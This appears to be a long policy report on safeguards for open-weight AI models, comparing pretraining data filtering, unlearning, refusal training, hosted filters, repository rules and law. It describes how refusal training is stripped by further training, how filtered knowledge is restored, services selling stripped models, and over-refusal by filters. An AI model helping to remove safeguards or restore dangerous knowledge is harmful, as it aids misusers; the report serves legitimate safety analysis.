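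Refusal training covers part of this gap. Filtering the training data has no effect on text supplied after training, but a model with its refusal training intact can decline to explain a dangerous document, whether or not it already knew the contents. That protection disappears if someone removes the refusal training. No combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the dangerous information.

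### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, so a developer that finds a gap in the filter later may have to repeat pretraining. Two other approaches start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material.

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The developer usually collects one set of texts on the subject to be forgotten and another on subjects to be kept, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first set and about as well as before on the second. Tamper-resistant training adjusts the weights so that later training takes longer to bring back an unwanted behavior. In principle, it could make refusals harder to remove as well as making forgotten knowledge harder to restore.

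Unlearning often seems to hide knowledge instead of deleting it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites research concluding that existing methods were not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88 percent after further training. Multiple-choice tests often exaggerate how well unlearning works, according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025). Many defenses of both kinds have proved weaker than first claimed. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns that even careful tests can make them look more durable than they are.

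Filtering's advantage depends on the type of filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared several filters with a leading unlearning method, using medical knowledge and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Restoring the knowledge in the largest model took 13 times as many training tokens after filtering individual tokens as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after filtering whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and found a far larger advantage over the methods they tested, so it would be unwise to rely on any single ratio.

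Another idea is to teach the model falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues had a closed model rewrite their biology documents with errors, then added the results to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat test. The researchers suspect that even false biology texts made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

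### What a $10,000 barrier would take

The number of training steps is hard to interpret without a price. O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks in about 17 hours on two chips, or about 34 chip-hours in total. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) allow close to 10 chip-hours for a single full attack, which would cost about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. An estimate from July 2026 put the cost at about $200, which is closer to the price of all four attacks. At either price, computing costs alone would stop hardly anyone who had the skill and the material.

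Suppose a government wants the cost of undoing a filter to stay at least $10,000 for the next three years, while it stockpiles protective equipment and improves the screening of DNA orders. Computing gets cheaper, so the cost has to start higher. If it falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, roughly the rate at which hardware has been improving, it will fall by a factor of about 2.7 (1.4³) over the three years, so it would have to start at about $27,000.

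Better algorithms may reduce the cost further. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year. Together with the hardware trend, this would reduce the cost by a factor of 4.2 a year, or about 74 over three years, so the barrier would have to start at about $740,000. The cost of undoing filtering would therefore have to rise from $200 by a factor of about 140 to offset the hardware trend alone, or 3,700 to offset both trends.

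The second figure may be too pessimistic, because Epoch AI's estimate is for training new models, and retraining a released model may not get cheaper at the same rate. But however good the filter is, nobody would have reason to pay more to retrain a filtered model than to train a similar one from scratch. At the faster rate, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $32,000 in four years.

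Undoing a filter could cost more in a larger model, because each training step costs more. The table shows the cost at each model size if it rose exactly in proportion to the number of parameters, starting from $200 for a model with 7 billion. The largest size is that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| Parameters | Cost today | After three years, falling 1.4 times a year | After three years, falling 4.2 times a year |
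|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $200 | $73 | $3 |
| 70 billion | $2,000 | $730 | $27 |
| 700 billion | $20,000 | $7,300 | $270 |
| 2.8 trillion | $80,000 | $29,000 | $1,100 |

Only the largest model would stay above $10,000 for three years, and only at the slower rate. For it to do so at the faster rate, the cost would have to rise by a factor of about 24 for every tenfold increase in parameters.

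Maiwald and colleagues made some of the first measurements of how the cost grows. They studied protein models, which process amino acid sequences much as language models process text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and filtering is their preferred safeguard. They trained models of five sizes without data on viral proteins, then measured how much further training restored the missing ability.

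Undoing the filter cost less than $80 even for the largest model tested. Although the computing power required rose more steeply between 150 million and 650 million parameters, it was only 3 to 6 times as high for the model with 3 billion parameters as for the one with 650 million, roughly in proportion to the 4.6-fold difference in size. Proportional growth is therefore a reasonable guess for much larger language models, but the models tested are a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3 and do a different job.

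These prices leave out the cost of finding suitable material. That cost is close to zero for proteins, since most of the relevant data is public, but it could be the largest expense for a language model if O'Brien and colleagues are right.

As with models stripped of refusals, one person can pay to restore the filtered knowledge and share the result. If that cost $10,000 and a thousand people downloaded the copy, it would work out to $10 per download. Such copies would probably be rarer than stripped models, however. Stripping can remove refusals on many subjects at once, so a hobbyist who wants help with a violent novel may also unlock answers about weapons. Restoring filtered knowledge requires material on that particular subject, and few people have an innocent reason to collect material on the most dangerous biology and publish a model trained on it.

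### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from which it had tried to remove some hacking ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up its later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

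Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model must turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

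The cuts therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it still completed four out of five. A person who wanted the missing ability could also use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test, according to Moonshot.

Moonshot had the limited goal of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also argued that open-weight models help organizations find flaws in their own software, including old programs that get little attention. The release may well have met the company's goal, because Moonshot says that closed models already available for at least three months are still better at hacking. It is much less successful at keeping attack skills from people who download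 the model.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with more post-training. The cuts therefore appear to have come after the original pretraining, so the model probably kept what Kimi K3 had already learned about security. This makes the case a poor test of what filtering from the start could achieve.

How easily someone could restore the lost 9.5 points is unknown. The model kept most of the skill and all of its general programming ability, which suggests it would relearn the rest quickly. But retraining a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters takes equipment that few people have. The experiments on biology and medicine can't settle the question, because they used far smaller models and were meant to keep a whole subject out of them. Moonshot could help answer it by having outside testers train the released model further and publishing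 how quickly it caught up with the unfiltered version.

### Harms that need no special knowledge

Casper and colleagues report that filtering out a whole scientific field has durable effects. That durability doesn't extend to simple tendencies such as toxicity, or to narrower topics within a science. Results also depend on how a developer does the filtering. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, and add that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why results differ.

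O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works for some subjects and fails for others. Precise technical facts appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can find and remove most of those documents. A tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere.

Most everyday misuse needs no precise facts either. Harassment and fraud require little more than ordinary language, so a model that can write a polite letter from a bank could write a fraudulent one even if its training data contained no examples of fraud.

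Hacking falls somewhere in between. Some attack techniques are specialized enough to filter out, but finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding the program. Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking ability after the company removed the security data, as one would expect if much of that ability came from general programming skill.

For these harms, refusals are often the only safeguard in the weights that can help, because a model can refuse based on the purpose a person reveals.

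Filtering out unpleasant material can even make refusals work less well. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies of models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful text, then trained to behave safely. These models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. One explanation is that a model has to learn to recognize abuse before it can reliably refuse to produce it. If so, a developer that wants a model to refuse requests for harassment reliably should keep some examples of harassment in the training data.

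A model may also work out dangerous knowledge from data that a filter correctly approved as harmless. Casper and colleagues note that language models can be surprisingly good at drawing general conclusions from scattered information. It is an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way, and whether larger models would need more extensive filtering. Filters also have to work in every language in the training data, which is difficult with material from the whole internet.

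### What filtering costs researchers

Removing knowledge from a model affects everyone who asks about the subject, including people who study disease, whereas a refusal affects one request, which the user may be able to reword. A filtered model may also give a confident wrong answer, which is arguably worse for a student than a refusal because the student may not notice the error.

How much harmless text is lost depends on how precise the filter is. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues saved nearly half of the final dataset's flagged documents by checking them instead of discarding them all. They deliberately removed too much, and expect that better filters could keep more harmless text.

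Maiwald and colleagues measured more directly how much filtering harms work on viruses. They tested how well protein models predict the effects of mutations. Such predictions could help someone develop a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average correlation between predictions and laboratory results by 0.124 across 31 sets of experiments on viral proteins. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Most of the loss was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, so filtering would mainly hinder researchers who study them.

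A narrower filter kept much of the effect. For models with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11 percent of the data, compared with 4.8 percent for the broadest filter, but did about three-fifths as much damage to the model's general ability with viral proteins. The models lost ability mostly on the virus families that the filter had removed. A developer could therefore target the most worrying viruses and leave researchers who study others largely unaffected, though it would still have to decide which research to sacrifice.

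Researchers can get around a filter in the same ways attackers can. A virologist can put the relevant papers in the prompt, or train the model on a laboratory's own collection for a modest sum. Professional researchers are more likely than a lone attacker to have the papers, the skill and a legitimate reason to ask for help. In the earlier calculation, *m* was the share of harm that comes from people who get around a safeguard, and *u* was the share of the burden that legitimate users avoid by getting around it. Filtering dangerous biology may have a lower *m* and a higher *u* than refusal training, though nobody has measured either share for it. If so, filtering would be a better trade-off for that subject.

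A developer could also make two versions of the model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. The developer can delete that part before a public release and offer the complete version to trusted users. An open-weight developer would have to keep the complete version closed, because a single leak would make the dangerous knowledge public. Researchers would regain access to the knowledge, but they could not run the complete model on their own machines.

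### Whether developers have to choose

Filtering and refusal training mostly complement each other. Filtering limits what someone can get from a model whose refusal training has been removed, while refusals can cover dangerous information in documents the user supplies and harms that need no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with both safeguards resisted some attacks better than models with either one alone.

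Filtering could also reduce over-refusal. A developer that had kept the most dangerous virology out of a model could let it answer more borderline questions from biologists, since answering one it should have refused would reveal less. The developer would have to be confident in its filter, and should still train the model to refuse when someone supplies the missing information.

The two methods compete more directly for specialists' time, and filtering may weaken refusals of requests involving harassment and other abuse. A developer that can afford only one method should choose according to the harm it expects. Filtering is more valuable for a powerful model that might otherwise help someone make a biological weapon, while refusal training is more valuable for a small model that knows little virology anyway and will mostly run inside chatbots and homework apps.

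Many developers can't filter the pretraining data because they start from a model that another company has already pretrained, as Nous Research did with its largest Hermes 4 model. They can still train the model to refuse or try to make it unlearn dangerous knowledge.

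## Filters, hosts and platforms: safeguards outside the model

Refusal training and pretraining filtering both shape the weights, so their effects are in every copy of a model. Other safeguards depend on the companies that handle the model after its release. The developer usually uploads it to a repository, a website where others can download it. A hosting company may then run it on its own chips and sell access. Other companies build applications on it, and some people download it and run it at home.

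| Where the model is | Safeguards outside the weights | Who can switch them off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Filters, monitoring, account checks | The developer |
| Repository | Rules for uploads, conditions for downloads, takedowns | The repository |
| Hosting company | Filters, monitoring, account checks, declining to run a model | The hosting company |
| Application | Filters, instructions to the model, limits on an agent's actions | The company that built it |
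| Private computer | Anything the user installs | The user |

Someone who runs the model alone controls all of these safeguards, so they do nothing to stop that person from misusing it.

### Filter models for companies

A filter model is a second AI model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI has released two that anyone can download, both retrained versions of its gpt-oss models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains how they work. The company using the filter writes its own policy and supplies it with each message. The filter returns a decision and its reasoning, and the company's software then blocks the message, lets it through or passes it to a person.

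A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, could have a policy that allows questions about safe doses but flags any message suggesting the customer plans an overdose. If the policy blocks too many questions from nurses, the pharmacy can rewrite it the same afternoon, whereas changing the main model's refusals would take more training.

Older filters usually learn one fixed policy from thousands of labeled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks, and that reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. Using the larger filter to check every question and answer from a chatbot of the same size might roughly triple a company's running costs. The company could save money by checking everything with a small, fast filter and sending only the doubtful cases to the larger one.

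The filter is a separate model, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't change it. A company could even switch to a model whose refusal training has been removed and keep the filter. But filters can also block harmless requests, as the one around Anthropic's Opus 5 often did on OR-Bench.

Filters also protect only the customers of companies that install them, and many companies may not. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's study of image tools on Hugging Face, a large model repository. Seven of the nine top tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and only 3 percent of the tools in the study had any moderation. Chatbot makers may be more careful, but the study is a reason not to assume that whoever deploys a model will add the missing safeguards.

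### How much use is hosted

Safeguards at hosting companies matter more if most people use open-weight models through a host. Nobody seems to have measured the split between hosted and local use, but hosted use is clearly very large. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56 percent of the tokens passing through the AI gateway of Vercel, a cloud company, in August 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, the hosting company Together AI says it processes more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks, another host, says it processes more than 40 trillion a day.

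Local use is harder to measure. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that data from hosted services leave out the small models people run on their own machines. The 175,108 exposed servers that SentinelLABS helped to find give a rough sense of scale. More than a third of them appeared only once in 293 days of scanning, but even if every one processed 100 tokens a second around the clock, together they would handle about 1.5 trillion tokens a day, or 4 percent of what Fireworks claims. Most private machines aren't exposed to the internet, so the scan misses them, but it would still take about 4.6 million machines running constantly at that rate to match Fireworks alone.

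Measured in tokens, most use of open-weight models is probably hosted. Companies have good reasons to pay a host. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, found that those using open models struggled most with deploying, scaling and maintaining them. Only 51 percent had an open model in production, compared with 63 percent of those using closed models.

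Token counts are a poor measure of misuse, though. A programming agent can use millions of tokens in a day, while a threatening letter takes a few hundred. People who want harmful help also have a reason to avoid a host that keeps records. Hosts could therefore apply safeguards to nearly all tokens and still miss many of the worst requests.

Customers of a host aren't necessarily using an intact model either. Fireworks says that more than 95 percent of its traffic comes from models specialized on customers' own data. If that training has weakened a model's refusals, the host could detect it by running the same safety test on every model it serves. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that services offering the same open-weight model differ in the exact variant they run, as well as in price, speed and reliability, so a company that moves to a cheaper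 host should check that the new service refuses what the old one did.

### What repositories allow

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents. The company can also moderate, case by case, models that don't clearly break a specific rule, though ConductAtlas notes that the policy doesn't define the criteria.

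Whether the policy allows a stripped model depends on what the model is designed for, and often the best evidence of that is the uploader's description. Someone may have stripped a model so that it would write violent fiction, even if it will also write malware on request.

In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that the company enforced this rule unevenly. In July it was hosting more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. In early October it took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that the uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed to anyone who accepted certain conditions. Models that other people advertised for attacks also stayed up, including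 one whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

The stakes are higher than they were for older models. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test once its safeguards were removed. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has also made Hugging Face's enforcement more of an issue.

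A rule that depends on model descriptions is easy to get around, since an uploader can delete the word "offensive" without changing the weights. It might still hinder casual misusers, who would probably search for such words. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from distributing such models to everyone.

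Labels are a milder measure, since they don't stop anyone from downloading a model. Lin and colleagues found a "not for all audiences" label on 16.5 percent of the models they identified as lacking safeguards. Members of the public can also report a model, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, a report opens a public discussion. This may put off people who would rather not argue with the uploader.

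A repository that admitted only verified companies would shut out a lot of legitimate work. Hugging Face (2026) reports that models from individuals, and from groups with no clear home country, account for about half of its downloads. A narrower step, checking the identity of people who upload models stripped of their refusal training, would at least give police someone to question.

### Why copies outlast a takedown

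Removing a stripped model from a repository rarely removes every copy. Other people repackage stripped models by compressing them to run on ordinary computers, and 10a Labs found that these are mostly not the people who did the stripping. Only 24 percent of those who strip models also repackage them. Repackagers copy from public pages without visible coordination, and some take requests. The person who stripped the model has no more control over these copies than the original developer.

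One account had published 192 stripped models, from which others made about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine per original. If a repository had an 80 percent chance of finding and deleting each file, independently of the others, at least one file would survive 49 percent of the time with an original and two copies. With an original and nine copies, that rises to 89 percent. These figures cover only one repository and exclude copies on private disks.

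One of the most active repackagers has disappeared from Hugging Face along with 936 compressed models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the models remain elsewhere.

Users can also move banned models to another platform. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded these image models to Hugging Face after another platform banned them under pressure from payment companies. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week later.

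10a Labs argues that acting against a few large repackagers would affect more of the supply than acting against the people who strip refusals from models, because repackaging is far more concentrated. That is probably true in the short run, but much of the repackaging is automated, so others could take it over. A takedown is likely to do most good in the first days, before anyone has repackaged the model. The UK AI Security Institute considers it worth halting downloads even after a release, because this can slow a model's spread. It also suggests replacing the model with a safer version so that people lose interest in the old one.

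### Paying someone else to run a stripped model

People who can't install a stripped model can now pay a company to run one. 10a Labs describes a service that sells access to mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside several with their refusals removed. The service commissioned one of these from a well-known maker of stripped models, and hobbyists then repackaged that model 73 times. The service's stripped models start at $0.20 per million input tokens, so reading a 500-token request costs about a hundredth of a cent. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, reports that another company launched a similar subscription service in September.

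These services weaken the deterrence argument, which relies partly on the trouble of finding a stripped model and running it. To use a hosted one, a casual misuser needs only an account and a way to pay.

A host, however, can apply safeguards that nobody can apply to a model on a private computer. It can filter out a few of the worst subjects, keep records for the police and close accounts. Payment companies can also put pressure on it, as they did on the image platform. If someone is going to use a stripped model anyway, the public may be safer if a careful company runs it. A company that keeps no records and sets no limits offers the convenience without these protections.

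### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer first offers a model through a service it monitors, and publishes the weights later. During the first stage, it can watch how people try to misuse the model, and then improve the refusals or decide to keep the weights private. It can also ask customers who they are before giving them access to sensitive abilities.

Moonshot followed this order with Kimi K3. It began offering the model as a service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. On July 23, four days before the weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published their preliminary assessment. They found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop working attacks.

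The 11-day interval gave outside testers time to report problems, which a release of weights without notice does not allow. But rare kinds of misuse may not show up in 11 days, and a first stage can change the outcome only if the developer is willing to delay the release. Even if no problems appear, the first stage reveals little about a copy with its safeguards removed, because customers of the service have used only the version with safeguards.

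### Testing before release, and duties for hosts

Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to try removing an advanced model's safeguards before publishing its weights, and to report the results. If the attempt succeeded and the model was highly capable, the developer might have to restrict or cancel the release.

Hadley knows of no major open-weight release that has published such a test. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss came close, but it measured what the stripped model could do, not how much effort the stripping took. Measuring abilities seems more useful. Refusal training takes so little effort to remove from most models that measuring the effort would usually confirm what people already know, whereas stripped models vary a great deal in what they can do.

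Hadley also argues that responsibility should extend to repositories and hosting companies, and that hosts should make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. A host could detect many of these models by sending each new model a few dozen harmful requests, since stripped models comply with most of them. An intact model that rarely refuses would give similar results, but a host might want to know about that too.

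Most people who use stripped models probably have innocent reasons, so a host that rejected them all would turn away many security analysts and novelists to stop a few criminals. Hadley suggests checking only large customers, which would spare most innocent users but miss criminals who need only a few answers. A host in a permissive country may ignore the duty to check.

Such duties also wouldn't reach the servers that SentinelLABS scanned. Many are on home internet connections, where no hosting company can switch them off. SentinelLABS couldn't determine the network type for 16 to 19 percent of the servers, depending on the method. Strangers can also use an exposed server without an account, while its owner pays for the electricity.

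### What the law asks

Developers can prohibit misuse in a model's license, but a license is difficult to enforce against someone who has already downloaded the weights. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in their license. Governments could require more by law, but the EU, the US, the UK and China set no definite legal standard for how hard a model's refusals must be to remove.

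The EU comes closest. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the strictest apply to the most capable models even if their weights are open. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act asks developers of the most capable models for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as retraining, taking into account how they release the model. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code concentrates on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release.

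These duties will rarely apply to someone who strips a model of its refusal training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. For OpenAI's larger open-weight model, that threshold would be about 700,000 chip-hours, while stripping can take minutes.

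The US has no comparable federal law. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's reporting requirements for advanced models, which left voluntary guidance on managing risk. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to set up voluntary reviews of models before release, focused on hacking. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it lets them choose their safeguards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it.

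The UK has no general AI law either. A bill that *Beyond the Binary* expected in 2025 had still not arrived by December 2026, and the government had indicated that international principles should come first. Parliament has passed a narrow ban on distributing tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, though it had not yet taken effect when Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported on it in June 2026. The ban probably would not cover a general-purpose language model stripped of its refusal training.

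China's 2023 rules apply to both open and closed models, but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They bind companies that offer AI services to the public in China, so they put more pressure on a hosting company than on someone at home running a model with its refusal training removed.

### When other safeguards can replace refusals

Refusals add least where a company already has a good filter that its customers can't change. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests and refuses 61 of them, about the rate for intact models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. Suppose also that a hypothetical filter catches 80 percent. If the two make mistakes independently, 8 requests get through with both in place, 20 with only the filter, 39 with only the refusals and 100 with neither. Refusals therefore stop 12 more requests when there is a filter and 61 when there isn't.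 The difference is probably larger in practice, because a request worded cleverly enough to get past one may well get past the other.

A company could reasonably rely on its filter and choose a model that refuses very little, especially if its customers are security analysts it has already vetted. It would need to keep the filter running and test it as carefully as it tests the model. A filter is a weaker substitute for the model's own training when customers are in distress. It can block a harmful reply or call a person in, but the company still depends on how the developer trained the main model to produce a kind reply.

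When someone uses an intact model without external filters, its refusals are the only protection against harmful requests. Examples include a child using a model offline on the family computer, and the customers of a small company that built a model into an app without adding a filter. Account checks, repository rules and the law don't protect these users when they make a request. Only the developer could have prepared the model for that request, and had to do so before publishing the weights.

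## How the value of refusals changes as open-weight models grow more capable

The value of refusal training depends on what the model could do without it. Refusals prevent little harm if the model can barely write a convincing phishing email. Newer open-weight models can write working attacks on web browsers, so their refusals can prevent far more harm. But people also have more reason to remove refusals from a more capable model, and those who could do the most damage with it are the least likely to put up with its refusals. Refusals may therefore prevent more harm with each generation of models, but a smaller share of the harm those models could do.

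### Adding up the harm

A rough estimate divides misusers into groups and multiplies four numbers for each group:

*harm averted = number of people × share who do not get a stripped model × share of requests the intact model refuses × harm per person helped*

The last number counts only harm that the person could not have done without the model. The formula also assumes that people give up when the intact model refuses. This overstates the harm averted, because some will reword the request or switch to another model. If only half gave up, every figure for harm averted below would be half as large.

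In an invented example, 10,000 casual misusers and 10 determined ones have access to a model that refuses 60 percent of harmful requests, about the rate for intact models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. With an early model, each casual misuser can do 1 unit of harm and each determined one 1,000. With a later model, those figures rise to 2 and 100,000. Models stripped of their refusal training are also easier to get by then, so fewer casual misusers stay with the intact version.

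| Stage and group | Stay with the intact model | Harm per person helped | Total possible harm | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, casual | 80% | 1 | 10,000 | 4,800 |
| Early, determined | 5% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Later, casual | 50% | 2 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Later, determined | 5% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |

Refusals avert 5,100 of 20,000 units at the early stage, or 25.5 percent. At the later stage they avert 36,000, about seven times as many, but that is only 3.5 percent of the 1,020,000 units at that stage.

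The share of harm that refusals prevent falls mainly because more of the possible harm comes from determined misusers, whom refusals hardly affect. Refusals prevent only 3 percent of this group's harm at either stage, because only 5 percent of the group stay with the model and it refuses 60 percent of their requests. The group accounts for half of the possible harm at first and 98 percent later, so the overall share falls towards 3 percent.

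A supporter of refusal training can point to the sevenfold increase, and a critic to the harm that refusals fail to prevent, which grows from 14,900 units to 984,000. Both are right, but the two figures matter for different decisions. When deciding whether to train refusals, a developer should compare the benefit with the drawbacks, including over-refusal, and on these numbers the case for training gets stronger. The developer should consider the remaining harm when deciding whether to release the weights at all.

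In the same example, refusals also become less valuable relative to other defenses. Suppose better screening of DNA orders and faster repair of software flaws would cut the harm from determined misusers by 10 percent. That would prevent 1,000 units of harm at the early stage, much less than refusals do, and 100,000 at the later stage, almost three times as much as refusals do. A government should then care more and more about those defenses, but this gives a developer no reason to stop training refusals.

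### Which assumptions matter

Most of the later benefit, 30,000 of the 36,000 units, comes from determined misusers who never get a stripped model. Five percent of 10 determined misusers is half a person. If refusals have a 3 percent chance of stopping each of the 10, they will stop nobody in this group in about three years out of four. The average benefit is high only because stopping one person would prevent so much harm.

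The 5 percent is a guess, since nobody has measured it. It probably isn't zero, because terrorist groups have reportedly worked around the safeguards on ordinary products instead of using models with their refusals removed. The result depends heavily on this figure. The table shows what happens at the later stage if one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Changed assumption | Harm averted | Share of total harm |
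|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 3.5% |
| Every determined misuser gets a stripped model | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| Only 10% of casual misusers stay with the intact model | 31,200 | 3.1% |
| The model refuses 30% of requests, not 60% | 18,000 | 1.8% |
| A casual misuser does 20 units of harm, not 2 | 90,000 | 7.5% |
| A determined misuser does 10,000 units of harm, not 100,000 | 9,000 | 7.5% |

For casual misusers alone, the benefit of refusals grows only if the harm each person can do rises by a larger factor than the one by which the share using the intact model falls. In the example, the harm doubles and the share drops from 80 to 50 percent, so the benefit rises by a quarter. If the share had dropped below 40 percent, the benefit would have shrunk.

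The number of misusers might also rise above 10,010, because better models attract more users of every kind and some people will attempt things they would not have considered without help. A larger number of casual misusers would raise both the benefit of refusals and their share of the total.

### What stripping adds in larger models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit FAR.AI, compared intact and stripped versions of models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by the share of harmful requests it complied with. They found that the difference between the stripped and intact versions' scores, which they call the safety gap, widens as models get larger.

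This can happen even if refusals work equally well at every size. Suppose a small model answers 40 percent of the questions correctly and a large one 80 percent, and that both comply with 10 percent of harmful requests when intact and 95 percent when stripped. The small model's score goes from 4 to 38 percent when someone strips it, and the large model's from 8 to 76 percent. The gap doubles because the large model knows twice as much. (These figures are invented, but FAR.AI's summary of the study does report that larger Llama models knew more about hazardous chemistry, and that they kept or improved on this knowledge after losing their refusals.)

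The score is a fairly crude measure of danger, and a high one doesn't show that a model could guide someone through an attack. The knowledge questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a stripped model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 25 percent if it complied with every request. The questions are also mostly harmless, and the researchers measured compliance on a separate set of harmful requests. They would have preferred to use realistic harmful requests with answers written by experts, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

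The safety gap is the help that an intact model's refusals withhold and a stripped copy would provide. A wider gap raises the value of refusals because each successful one prevents more, but also lowers it because people have more reason to look for a stripped copy.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made a worst-case version of it by removing its refusals and training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes this work, assumes an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help with creating a known biological threat.

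Refusals made a large difference on one biology test, which requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the worst-case version did better than human experts, who score about 20 percent. Most of the other biology tests consist of harmless questions about related skills, which the released model seldom refused.

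The worst-case version fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High level, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. In separate tests with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 using a web browser. OpenAI had not given the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison probably understates what a determined misuser could already have done with those models.

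On the hacking tasks, removing refusals changed nothing because the unmodified model never refused any of them. The extra training barely helped either. Without hints, no version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated attacks on a network, and neither did o3.

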